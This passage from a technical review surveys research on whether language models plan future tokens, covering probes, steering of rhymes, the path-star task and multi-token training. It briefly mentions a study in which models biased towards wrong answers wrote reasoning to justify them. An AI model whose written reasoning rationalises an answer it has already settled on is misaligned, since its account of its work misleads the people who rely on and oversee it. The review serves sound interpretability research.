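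Story position alone probably doesn't account for the large difference in loss between the normal and myopic models. The 21 features do not include records of characters (such as Marta's profession), objects or earlier events. Such records seem more likely than parts of speech to depend on pre-caching, and more important for a coherent story.

### Estimating later use in Gemma 2

Training a large model again would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a different method for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They removed a feature from one hidden state of the finished model and looked at how its predictions changed.

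They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. Many of these directions correspond to properties people can describe, such as "colons or punctuation marks". Their autoencoder covers the residual stream at layer 15 and has 16,384 features.

Suppose someone removes the feature with direction w at position i. Let D_j be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and altered predictions at position j. The ratio they calculated is

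Q(w) = (sum of D_j over later positions j > i) / D_i

If removing a feature changes the next-token prediction by 0.1 and the later predictions by 0.3 in total, Q is 3. The higher Q is, the more the feature matters for later predictions relative to the next one.

The argument that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence starts from the fact that both gradients pass through the state at i. If Δ is the difference between the feature's altered and normal values, the influence of either part is

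Δ wᵀ J Jᵀ g

where J describes how the state responds to the weights, as before, and g is the gradient of the relevant losses with respect to the state. Three approximations then lead to Q:

- The matrix J Jᵀ cancels from the ratio. Rofin and colleagues move it outside the product, which is valid only if it acts like a single number, meaning that training can change every direction in the state equally easily and independently.
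- The remaining product, Δ w · g, stands in for the increase in loss when the feature changes by Δ.
- The model's probabilities match the true ones, in which case the average increase in loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Q therefore estimates which losses would do most to restore the feature if someone damaged it in the finished model, not which losses originally built it. A feature that arose through direct learning can still have a high Q if later positions came to depend on it and the next prediction no longer does. Rofin and colleagues accept that Q describes only the region around the finished model, not the whole course of training.

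For each feature, they chose texts in which it was highly active, removed it at the token where it was most active, and measured the effect on predictions within a window of ten further tokens. They excluded features whose removal had little effect on any of these predictions, which left 14,565.

Many of the features with extreme values of Q were related to computer code, but they appeared at both extremes, so the result does not show that code features in general are pre-cached. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions, and the lowest, 0.002, to a feature for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. The ten lowest also included features for French pronouns and the article "An".

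To test the pattern across all the features, Rofin and colleagues had a language model classify them using another model's descriptions. They called a feature formal if its description related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. The logarithm of Q had a standard deviation of 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the others. One standard deviation multiplies or divides Q by about 5.1 for formal features and 3.4 for the rest, so formal features are more common at both extremes.

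They also generated text while adding one feature at a time to the hidden states. Adding features with high Q produced more code and punctuation than average, while adding features with low Q did not. This supports a link between later use and formal text without relying on automatic descriptions. A plausible reason for the link is that code often requires keeping track of structure, such as which brackets are still open, over many tokens.

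The predictability of code could also inflate Q. When the next token is almost certain, removing a feature may barely change that prediction. D_i is then close to zero, and even a modest effect on later tokens produces a very large ratio. Rofin and colleagues average the scores over several texts, so one text with a tiny D_i can dominate a feature's result. A value in the thousands therefore doesn't mean the feature has an exceptionally large effect on later tokens.

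### Later use without look-ahead

Finally, Rofin and colleagues tested whether the features that matter most for later predictions also reveal later tokens. They trained linear maps on Gemma's layer 15 state to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. They then measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions in the state that each map relied on most. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, features with high Q should have aligned best.

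The correlation was negative at every distance. Features with high Q tended to be less useful for predicting later tokens than features that mainly affected the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than planning.

This is good evidence about short-range look-ahead. If a linear map can predict a word three places ahead mainly from features that also help predict the next word, we don't need to assume that the model computed anything specifically for the later word. In a passage about a hospital, for example, a feature for medical vocabulary would help predict both words.

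But the breadcrumbs hypothesis of Wu and colleagues also concerns how later positions come to find useful information in earlier states, and the experiment provides much less evidence about that. A feature can be essential to a later computation without predicting the result. For example, in the version of their sine task where only one answer in a hundred uses the sum, a single sine explains only about 0.005% of the variance in the next position's answer (calculated from the task's definition). A linear map trained to predict that answer would make almost no use of the sine, even though the normal model learned to compute it.

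In Conditioned Majority, a record that a token came after "A" doesn't help predict the next few random tokens, but the model needs it to work out the answer. Similarly, in a computer program, a record that the current line belongs to a class definition can affect the indentation of many later lines without predicting the token exactly four places ahead. One might therefore expect a negative correlation if pre-cached features are mostly used as inputs to later computations.

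The ratio is also poorly suited to testing the breadcrumbs hypothesis. A feature that strongly affects both the next prediction and later ones is a good candidate for a breadcrumb, but it can have the same Q as a feature that weakly affects both. A more direct test would use the same interventions to check whether the features that matter most for the next prediction also tend to matter most for later ones, as they should under the hypothesis.

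The kind of text may also have affected the correlation. The linear maps were trained on a broad mixture of text, so training would probably have done little to make them use features that are active only in rare kinds of code, even if those features would be informative there.

The ten-token window leaves out longer-range effects. If Gemma recorded Marta's profession at her first mention and used it only after the nurse's shout, ten sentences later, Q would not include that benefit. The feature that records her profession might appear direct because of a small effect on "yawned", or it might be among the 1,819 features that Rofin and colleagues left out because removing them seemed to change so little.

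## Future words found and changed inside trained models

The tests on Gemma measured which predictions depend on a feature. Other researchers have looked for the later words themselves, either by reading them from a hidden state or by changing that state and checking whether the model writes something different several words later.

### Reading several tokens from one state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how well a single hidden state predicts what a model will write two or more tokens later. They used GPT-J-6B, a pre-trained model with 28 layers. They tried four ways of predicting the tokens up to i+4 from the state at position i:

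- a linear map from the state to a score for every token in the vocabulary
- a linear map from the state to GPT-J's last-layer state at the later position, which GPT-J's own output matrix then converts into scores
- a transplant of the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", which GPT-J then continues
- the same transplant into a learned prompt, made of ten vectors that they optimised for each layer to bring out the original continuation

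For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". If it also writes "New York City" when only the last state from that sentence is inserted into an unrelated prompt, the information must have come from that state.

Learned prompts worked best, matching GPT-J's later output more than 48% of the time at some layers. For token i+2, the linear maps were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, and the unrelated prompts about 20% (calculated from the separate results for short and long tokens). A baseline using only token-pair counts scored 20.1%.

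The learned prompts predicted later tokens most accurately from middle-layer states, whereas next-token accuracy peaked at the last layer. This pattern fits the architecture, in which only the last layer is used for the next token alone, and matches the RRXOR results.

Accuracy at longer distances is harder to interpret. For token i+4, learned prompts still scored 46.9%, but the linear maps fell to about 15%, partly because the transplant methods receive the tokens in between. Given "New York", a language model may well predict "City" without the transplanted state. A run with the same tokens and a state from some other text would show how much the state contributes, but Pal and colleagues' baselines don't include one. The linear maps don't receive the tokens in between, so their decline is a better guide to how quickly the readable information fades.

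The test texts were also easier than average, because Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Even at these positions, the method found later words mostly where the text was predictable. Its accuracy for token i+2 was 26% where the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% where confidence was above 90%.

### Predictable text without preparation

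A probe can predict later words from a state that contains nothing about them. If a state records only that the next token is "New", a linear map can still output "York" for token i+2, because it can learn from its own training examples that "York" often follows "New". The prediction of "York" would then come from the probe rather than the network. The token-pair baseline checks for this, and the linear maps beat it by only about five percentage points.

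Topics have a similar effect over longer distances. Suppose "doctor" makes up 2% of the words in hospital stories and 0.02% of the words elsewhere. If a state records only that the text is a hospital story, "doctor" is a hundred times more likely than in other text, both as the next word and as the word fifty places ahead. A probe for distant words will therefore succeed even if the network records the topic only to predict the next word, which is what the breadcrumbs hypothesis and the negative correlation in Gemma 2 would suggest it does.

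In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a more extreme example, in which a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. They also point out that probes can decode information that a network never uses.

They apply this criticism to two studies from 2025. Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories and used probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict properties of the stories. Pochinkov decoded the topic of the next paragraph from the state just before it. Both results show that information about the coming text is available early. But a prompt that asks for a sad story about a dog already determines much of the story, so finding some of it in the prompt's states is weak evidence of a plan.

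A stricter control would compare contexts that lead to the same next-token probabilities but different later text, as some histories do in RRXOR. A probe that can distinguish these contexts detects information beyond the next-token prediction. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, so researchers usually rely on weaker controls, such as predicting the same property from prompt length or choosing tasks where the topic doesn't reveal the property.

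### How far ahead a chain of thought is readable

Written reasoning offers tasks of this kind. Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. If a model computes its answer early, a probe might find that answer in the hidden states before the steps are complete.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this with a probe called Tele-Lens. For a state h and a distance of δ tokens, it computes

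new state = GeLU((h + e_δ) A) B

where e_δ is a learned vector for the distance, A and B are narrow learned matrices, and GeLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The model's own output matrix then turns the new state into token probabilities. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict each of the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer, on twelve kinds of problem.

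They studied Qwen3-32B, an openly available model that can reason before it answers, and a seven-billion-parameter model that they trained with reinforcement learning on the twelve tasks. Because the smaller model reasoned more briefly and consistently, they treated its results as an upper bound on planning.

In the Parity task, the model must say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the sequence in writing. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer after each of the last digits, where 0.5 is a guess:

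| Digits still to count | Model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| two | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| one | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| none | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The whole sequence is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. With one digit left, the model would only need to combine that digit with the count it has just written. The probe showed no sign that either model had done so. In another task, Cycle, the model must determine whether a path connects two points in a network of arrows. The answer became readable in that task only after the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

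The critic in the LessWrong exchange had made an exception for details that later tokens will supply more easily. A running count is a good example. A model that will soon write down the count gains little from computing it in advance, and a long sequence may require more steps than its layers can perform. Without written reasoning, both models' answers on Parity were close to random.

On questions of general knowledge, by contrast, the probe often found the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to reply immediately, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a rough impression, not the result of planned reasoning. A limited probe might also have missed some of the information in the state. The researchers could still use the predictions to shorten responses, by making Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning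 when the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. This happened on 16.2% of the questions in one commonsense test and never on Parity, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The probe's predictions of the next eight tokens became less accurate with distance. For the model trained on the tasks, the true token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two steps. Only highly regular reasoning, as in Parity, remained predictable further ahead. The main published curve uses the last layer, so it may understate how far ahead tokens can be predicted from earlier layers.

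The length predictions show why controls matter. In Parity, the probe's estimate at the start of the reasoning correlated strongly with the final length. This could happen even if the model hadn't planned all its steps, because longer sequences take longer to count and the length of the sequence is visible in the prompt. In Cycle, the amount of reasoning depends on the distance between the two points rather than the length of the prompt, and the probe did badly.

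Other work has found answers much earlier when the model doesn't have to calculate them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. The hint there supplies the answer before the reasoning starts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites further evidence that probes can predict whether a chain of thought will succeed, and that the chain's hidden states can yield the right answer even when it ends in a wrong one. The short horizon in Parity therefore applies to results that a model has yet to compute, not to everything it will write.

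### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the later text changes as predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found and changed future words inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced how these features influenced one another and the output, and checked the results by changing the corresponding directions in the original model.

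In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

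Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the line break made the model more likely to end on "habit" and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" feature had promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". With the feature suppressed, the model produced a line that led naturally to "habit". The expected ending had therefore influenced which words came before it.

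The researchers also inserted words of their own. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time, and only the change at the line break had an effect. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense but does not rhyme. In one published example, the line ended with "hare" instead, which suggests that the feature represents a meaning as well as a particular word.

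The 70% figure measures how well the researchers could control the ending, not how often Claude plans a rhyme on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned the ending, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. The experiment is strong evidence that such planning can occur, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

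### Steering rhymes and answers in 23 models

Maar and colleagues developed a cheaper test that other researchers could repeat on open models. They used 23 models with one to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they had another model write 105 first lines. They then calculated the average difference between the hidden states for two families:

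steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for family B − average state for family A)

When a couplet should rhyme with A, adding this vector to a single state steers the model towards B. Maar and colleagues estimated the vectors from 85 lines per family and tested them on the other 20, generating 50 versions of the second line for each. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

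In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The clearest exceptions were the pre-trained versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position with the strongest effect for each pair of rhyme families, so these results show the best case for steering.

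To test whether each model prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. If the earlier words in the second line hadn't been chosen to fit the rhyme, the new word should belong to the original rhyme family only as often as chance predicts. In all 23 models, it did so more often. The rate was similar for lines steered toward a different rhyme, when the new word was checked against that rhyme.

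A shared topic could explain part of this result. First lines that end in "light" or "night" are often about the sky, and a second line on the same subject may end in "bright" without any planning. Steering partly controls for this, because the first line stays the same. But an average over 85 lines about moons and evenings may reflect their subject as well as their rhyme, so the steering vector could change both.

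In every model, steering worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Steering there changes the model's record of how a word already written sounds, which may have much the same effect as replacing "wing" with "light" in the text. The model could then find a rhyme when one is due, without having planned a particular ending. A line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there shows at least that the model has moved information forward. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a strong effect at the line break.

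In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information. Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually near the end. In four examples, copying just these two heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's preferred continuation. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when the researchers blocked attention to only one of the last word and the line break, but it did badly when they blocked both.

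The same method was used on questions with one-word answers, such as "elephant" and "whale". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark changed both the answer and the article before it. For example, steering towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common. However, the steering vector came from different questions about elephants and whales, so it may have changed the model's representation of the question's topic. In that case, the answer need not have been present at the question mark.

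### Models that plan only a little

Hanna and Ameisen set a higher standard for planning. A hidden state must represent a later word, cause the model to write that word, and also cause it to write words that lead up to that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a state at "Texas" might already represent "Austin" and help produce it two words later. By their definition, this would count as planning only if the representation of "Austin" also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would fit any capital.

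Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the answer is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a related test, the smaller models could subtract four dogs from five and still write "there are 1 dog", which showed that they weren't simply failing to find the answer.

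Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for words like "accountant" at the position before the article. Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved the models that had failed at it. Multiplying random features didn't help. When they changed the "accountant" features but held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. The noun therefore seems to influence the article largely through other features, some of which represent the choice between "a" and "an".

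Longer-range planning was rare. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often identified the rhyme in advance, but they seldom used a planned word to shape the line. When Hanna and Ameisen added features for a planned word in prose, the models planned to some extent, and larger models planned more.

These results seem to conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, who report evidence of planning in every model, including those from the Qwen3 family. But the two studies looked for different things. Maar and colleagues measured whether a line as a whole favours one of many words with the right sound, and tested this by strongly changing the state. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a particular word that the model had selected without intervention. A model could track the required sound and start to favour suitable phrases near the end of the line without selecting a word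 at the start. The transcoders may also have missed some features.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that a planning site, a position where the model gathers information about the coming words, forms only at certain scales and in certain architectures. A model can lack one even if its states contain that information. This agrees with the finding that only some Gemma models responded strongly to steering at the line break. The planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be a poor guide to what other models do, even ones that rhyme well.

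### Pre-trained and post-trained versions

Planning in a chatbot may come from reinforcement learning, so the studies differ in how much they reveal about pre-training:

| Study | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | pre-training only |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | post-trained |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | pre-trained and post-trained versions |
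| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters | mainly post-trained |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B and a model based on Qwen2.5-7B | post-trained |

Maar and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested pre-trained and post-trained versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, which had no public pre-trained version. The post-trained versions rhymed more consistently and generally scored higher on the measures of planning. Steering also affected them more strongly on questions where either of two answers would fit. But the pre-trained versions showed weaker forms of the same effects, so post-training does not seem to create the mechanism from scratch.

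The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of next-token training on human writing. Recent pre-training data contain a lot of chatbot output, as the defender in the LessWrong exchange observed, and a model could learn some habits of post-trained models by predicting that output. The versions also differ in rhyming ability, and all of Maar and colleagues' rhyme measures rise with that ability. A post-trained model may therefore score higher partly because it more often recognises that the task is to write a rhyme.

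### Which losses could have built these features

Even a feature that clearly represents a future word may owe its existence to the next-token loss at its own position. The choice between "a" and "an" is the simplest case. Suppose a model is certain that an article comes next, and that the noun after it will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 or "bookkeeper" with 0.2. The best prediction for the article is then

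p("an") = 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

If the text continues with "an", a model that has worked out the noun has a loss of 0.22. A model that ignores the noun and gives "an" a probability of 0.2, because it is the rarer article, has a loss of 1.61. Working out the noun therefore lowers the loss on the article itself, so direct learning could build the "accountant" feature. Even a myopic model could in principle learn to plan in this sense.

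The "Austin" example is the reverse. A feature for "Austin" at "Texas" would not help predict "is", so it fails Hanna and Ameisen's test for planning, but pre-caching could explain such a feature. The presence or absence of planning in their sense is therefore not evidence for or against pre-caching.

Rhyme is harder to classify. In Claude's couplet, the word after the line break was "His", which could begin a line with almost any ending. The loss on "His" therefore probably did little to train the model to represent "rabbit" at the line break. The losses on later words could have trained it to do this, because the "rabbit" feature helps predict both "like" and "rabbit".

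Circuit sharing could also have produced the feature. Just before the end of a rhyming line, the next-token loss directly rewards a model for turning the sound of "grab it" into candidates such as "rabbit" and "habit". The same weights operate at the line break. If the state there already encodes the sound, these weights may produce the candidates early, without any signal from later tokens. Lindsey and colleagues' "green" feature partly fits this account because it is also active on the word "green" in many ordinary contexts. The model did not need a special feature for planned words, although it still had to learn to activate the feature at the line break and use it later.

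Changing the states of a trained model can't distinguish between these explanations, because a feature has the same effects on the text whichever losses produced it. One test would be to train a normal and a myopic model on the same verse and insert planned words at the line break in both. If the insertions worked equally well in the myopic model, later-token gradients would not be necessary for this kind of planning. None of these studies made that comparison.

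## Where next-token training fails to produce look-ahead

In ordinary training, gradients from errors on later tokens reach earlier states, but models do not always learn to look ahead as a result. In the path-star task, a small puzzle from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), models learn to continue a path but not to choose the right one.

### A graph with one real choice

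A path-star graph has several arms leading out of one start node. For example:

7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 1 → 8 → 5

The model receives the edges in random order, such as "9 4, 7 1, 3 9, 8 5, 7 3, 1 8", followed by the start and the goal. If the start is 7 and the goal is 5, it must write the path "7 1 8 5". The numbers change from graph to graph, so memorising them doesn't help.

The only real choice is the first step from 7. There is an easy way to make it, which is to work backwards from the goal: 8 leads to 5, 1 leads to 8, and 7 leads to 1. However, teacher forcing supplies the true path so far, which makes every later step easier still:

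| True path so far | Next node | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | work backwards from 5 |
| 7 1 | 8 | find the edge that starts at 1 |
| 7 1 8 | 5 | find the edge that starts at 8 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

Once the model has learned the lookup, the losses on later tokens produce almost no gradient. With the logarithmic loss, the gradient on the true token's score is the model's probability for that token minus one. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.999, that gradient is only −0.001, and the gradient flowing back through attention shrinks with it. The loss on the first step stays at 0.69, the value for a random guess between two arms.

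Bachmann and Nagarajan train only on the path, so the states in the edge list receive gradients only from the losses on later tokens. To find the edge that starts at 1, it helps if the state at "8" in the edge "1 8" already records that 1 came before it, as in an induction head. The later losses can train the model to store this, but they become small before they have taught it to work backwards from the goal.

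That leaves the loss on the first node, which does not reward partial progress. If a model takes one wrong step on the way back from the goal, it ends up at an unrelated node. With 10 candidate operations at each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only the correct one lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan note exceptions, such as when a model is already biased toward repeating the same operation at every step, which would leave only ten possibilities. *The Belief State Transformer* also proves that, once the lookup is perfect, learning the path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously difficult with gradient descent.

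### Ordinary, teacherless and reversed training

Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and then tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, pre-trained on text, got completely right. Path length is the number of nodes, including the start.

| Arms | Path length | Ordinary | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
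| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Ordinary training did no better than picking an arm at random. Teacherless training replaces the true path in the input with copies of a meaningless placeholder, so the model has to predict every node from the graph and the query:

teacherless loss = −sum of log p(path node i | graph, start, goal, placeholders) over all i

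Without the previous node, the lookup no longer works. The model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it were working backwards. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal to the start, so every step is a lookup and requires no choice.

Teacherless training was unreliable. A small transformer trained from scratch solved only the smallest graphs with it, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the models could not even fit the training data.

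Two further tests support the shortcut explanation. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node, the ordinary models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms. They had learned to follow edges without regard to the goal. The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which rules out the lookup. It still performed at chance, with 50.2% for two arms and 18.9% for five. The first node therefore seems hard to learn even without the lookup. The lookup does harm by letting the model predict the later targets without learning the intermediate steps that those targets could have taught.

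### How much depends on the puzzle

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the results of teacherless training as further evidence against teacher forcing, although the teacherless method did not work consistently. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the puzzle's design is more to blame than teacher forcing.

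Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 100 million freshly generated examples. Under ordinary training, they still failed on graphs with only nine nodes. But several small changes made at least some graphs learnable while keeping next-token prediction and teacher forcing:

- hiding or replacing some of the true path nodes in the input
- naming a random node on the correct arm as the target, instead of always the last one
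- mixing graphs of different sizes
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

Random targets and mixed sizes leave the lookup available, so the shortcut alone cannot explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that these changes help by providing easier versions of the same search. If the target is 8, the model needs only one backward step to find 1. Once it has learned that step, it needs only one more when the target is 5. The original puzzle always requires the whole search and provides only one useful training token for learning it.

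Another experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in following each arm to its end rather than in choosing between arms. Frydenlund had models write the first and last node of every arm before giving their answer. The models learned to list the first nodes but generally could not match them to the right ends, which requires only following edges. Only four of 80 runs solved the task.

These results count against the broad conclusion that next-token training cannot teach planning. But none of the changes worked well as graphs grew, and random targets succeeded in only three of 20 runs with the original data settings. Frydenlund also does not settle why the easier versions are necessary.

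It is unclear how often ordinary text creates the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to deduce each resolution from the preceding backstory without learning to plan that backstory in advance. They did not test this idea or very large models. A large text collection contains many problems in both easy and hard versions, which should help if Frydenlund is right.

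### Predicting several tokens at once

One response is to include later tokens in the loss at every position. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models with

L_n = −sum of log p_k(token i+k | tokens 1 to i) over all i and k = 1 to n

Setting n to 1 gives the ordinary loss. All n predictions start from the same shared layers, and each distance k has its own output head, a small additional network. The gradients from the heads add up in the shared state at position i, along with the gradients that reach it from later positions through attention. In the example graph, with n = 3, the state at the start of the path must support predictions of 1, 8 and 5 before any of them appears in the input. Developers can discard the extra heads after training.

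To keep the comparison fair, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one shared layer for each layer they added in the heads. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that models with seven billion parameters solved in one attempt:

| Test | Training tokens | Next-token | Four-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 200 billion | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 200 billion | 22.8 | 24.0 |
| APPS, introductory | 200 billion | 2.8 | 1.6 |
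| MBPP | 1 trillion | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| HumanEval | 1 trillion | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| APPS, introductory | 1 trillion | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The benefit of multi-token training grew with model size. At 13 billion parameters, multi-token models solved 17% more MBPP problems and 12% more HumanEval problems than next-token models, but the smallest multi-token models did worse than their next-token counterparts. Results on ordinary language were mixed. Summaries improved, but on multiple-choice tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion training tokens and behind after 500 billion.

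In an experiment with children's stories, Gloeckle and colleagues gave the characters random two-token names and tested whether small models could complete a name they had already seen. Models with up to 30 million non-embedding parameters did this much better after two-token training than after next-token training. The advantage had disappeared by 100 million parameters. It also disappeared at most sizes when the training data included enough books for models to learn to copy early. The extra loss seems to have helped small models discover a copying mechanism that larger models, or models with better data, can find through next-token training.

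Gloeckle and colleagues also offer a more general explanation, which they label as speculation. If X is the next token, Y the one after it, and I(X;Y) the information that each provides about the other, then

next-token loss: H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y)

two-token loss: H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The last term appears anyway as the ordinary loss at the next position. The two-token loss therefore doubles the weight on the information the two tokens share, which favours correctly predicting the choices that shape the rest of the text.

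### Requiring a summary of everything that follows

Multi-token prediction covers only a few tokens, and predicting each one separately can miss how they depend on each other. Suppose one history leads to "0 0" or "1 1" with equal probability, and another to "0 1" or "1 0". In both cases, each token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so separate predictions can be perfect even if the model doesn't distinguish the two histories. *The Belief State Transformer* proves that multi-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a full belief state, just as next-token prediction doesn't.

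The paper's alternative uses two networks during training. One reads the beginning of a text forwards and produces a state f_i after token i. The other reads the end of the text backwards and produces a state b_j for everything from token j onwards. Two heads receive both states and predict the tokens at either edge of the gap between them:

L = −average of [log p_next(token i+1 | f_i, b_j) + log p_prev(token j−1 | f_i, b_j)] over pairs i < j

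Training combines each forward state with many different endings to make predictions, so a 1,000-token text gives roughly 500,000 pairs. In the example graph, suppose the forward network has read up to "7" and the backward network has read only the final "5". To predict "8", the heads need information about the edges, which only the forward state can provide.

If both heads predict perfectly, the forward state must be a belief state. It contains enough information to generate the rest of the text backward, one token at a time, from the last token to position i+1. At test time, the backward network receives an empty ending, and the model writes from left to right as usual.

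This method solved all three path-star shapes in the paper: two arms of length 5, five arms of length 5, and two arms of length 20. Next-token training remained at chance, and teacherless training solved only the first shape. Removing either the backward network or the prediction of the previous token reduced performance to chance. Naming intermediate nodes as goals also failed, but Frydenlund attributes that failure to settings such as reusing a fixed set of graphs. On short children's stories, GPT-4 judged the method's output better than that of a model trained to fill in missing passages. The researchers have not shown that the advantage extends to large models.

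Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, use one extra head to predict a summary of the later text:

L = next-token loss + average of d(A_i, a_i)

A_i is the head's prediction from the shared state at position i, a_i is the true summary, and d measures the difference between them. In the simpler version, a_i lists which tokens occur in a window starting at token i+2, without their order. In the learned version, a separate model reads the text backward from the end, and a_i is its hidden state after it reads token i+2. Because that model's task is to predict token i+1, its state should retain the parts of the later text that are relevant to that token.

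On path-star graphs with two arms of length 6 or 8, training with the list of later tokens led to perfect accuracy across five random seeds, while next-token and two-token training failed. Multi-token prediction could not solve the longer graphs even with four extra heads.

Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens. The table shows the percentage of mathematics and programming problems that the models solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test.

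| Test | Next-token | Two-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

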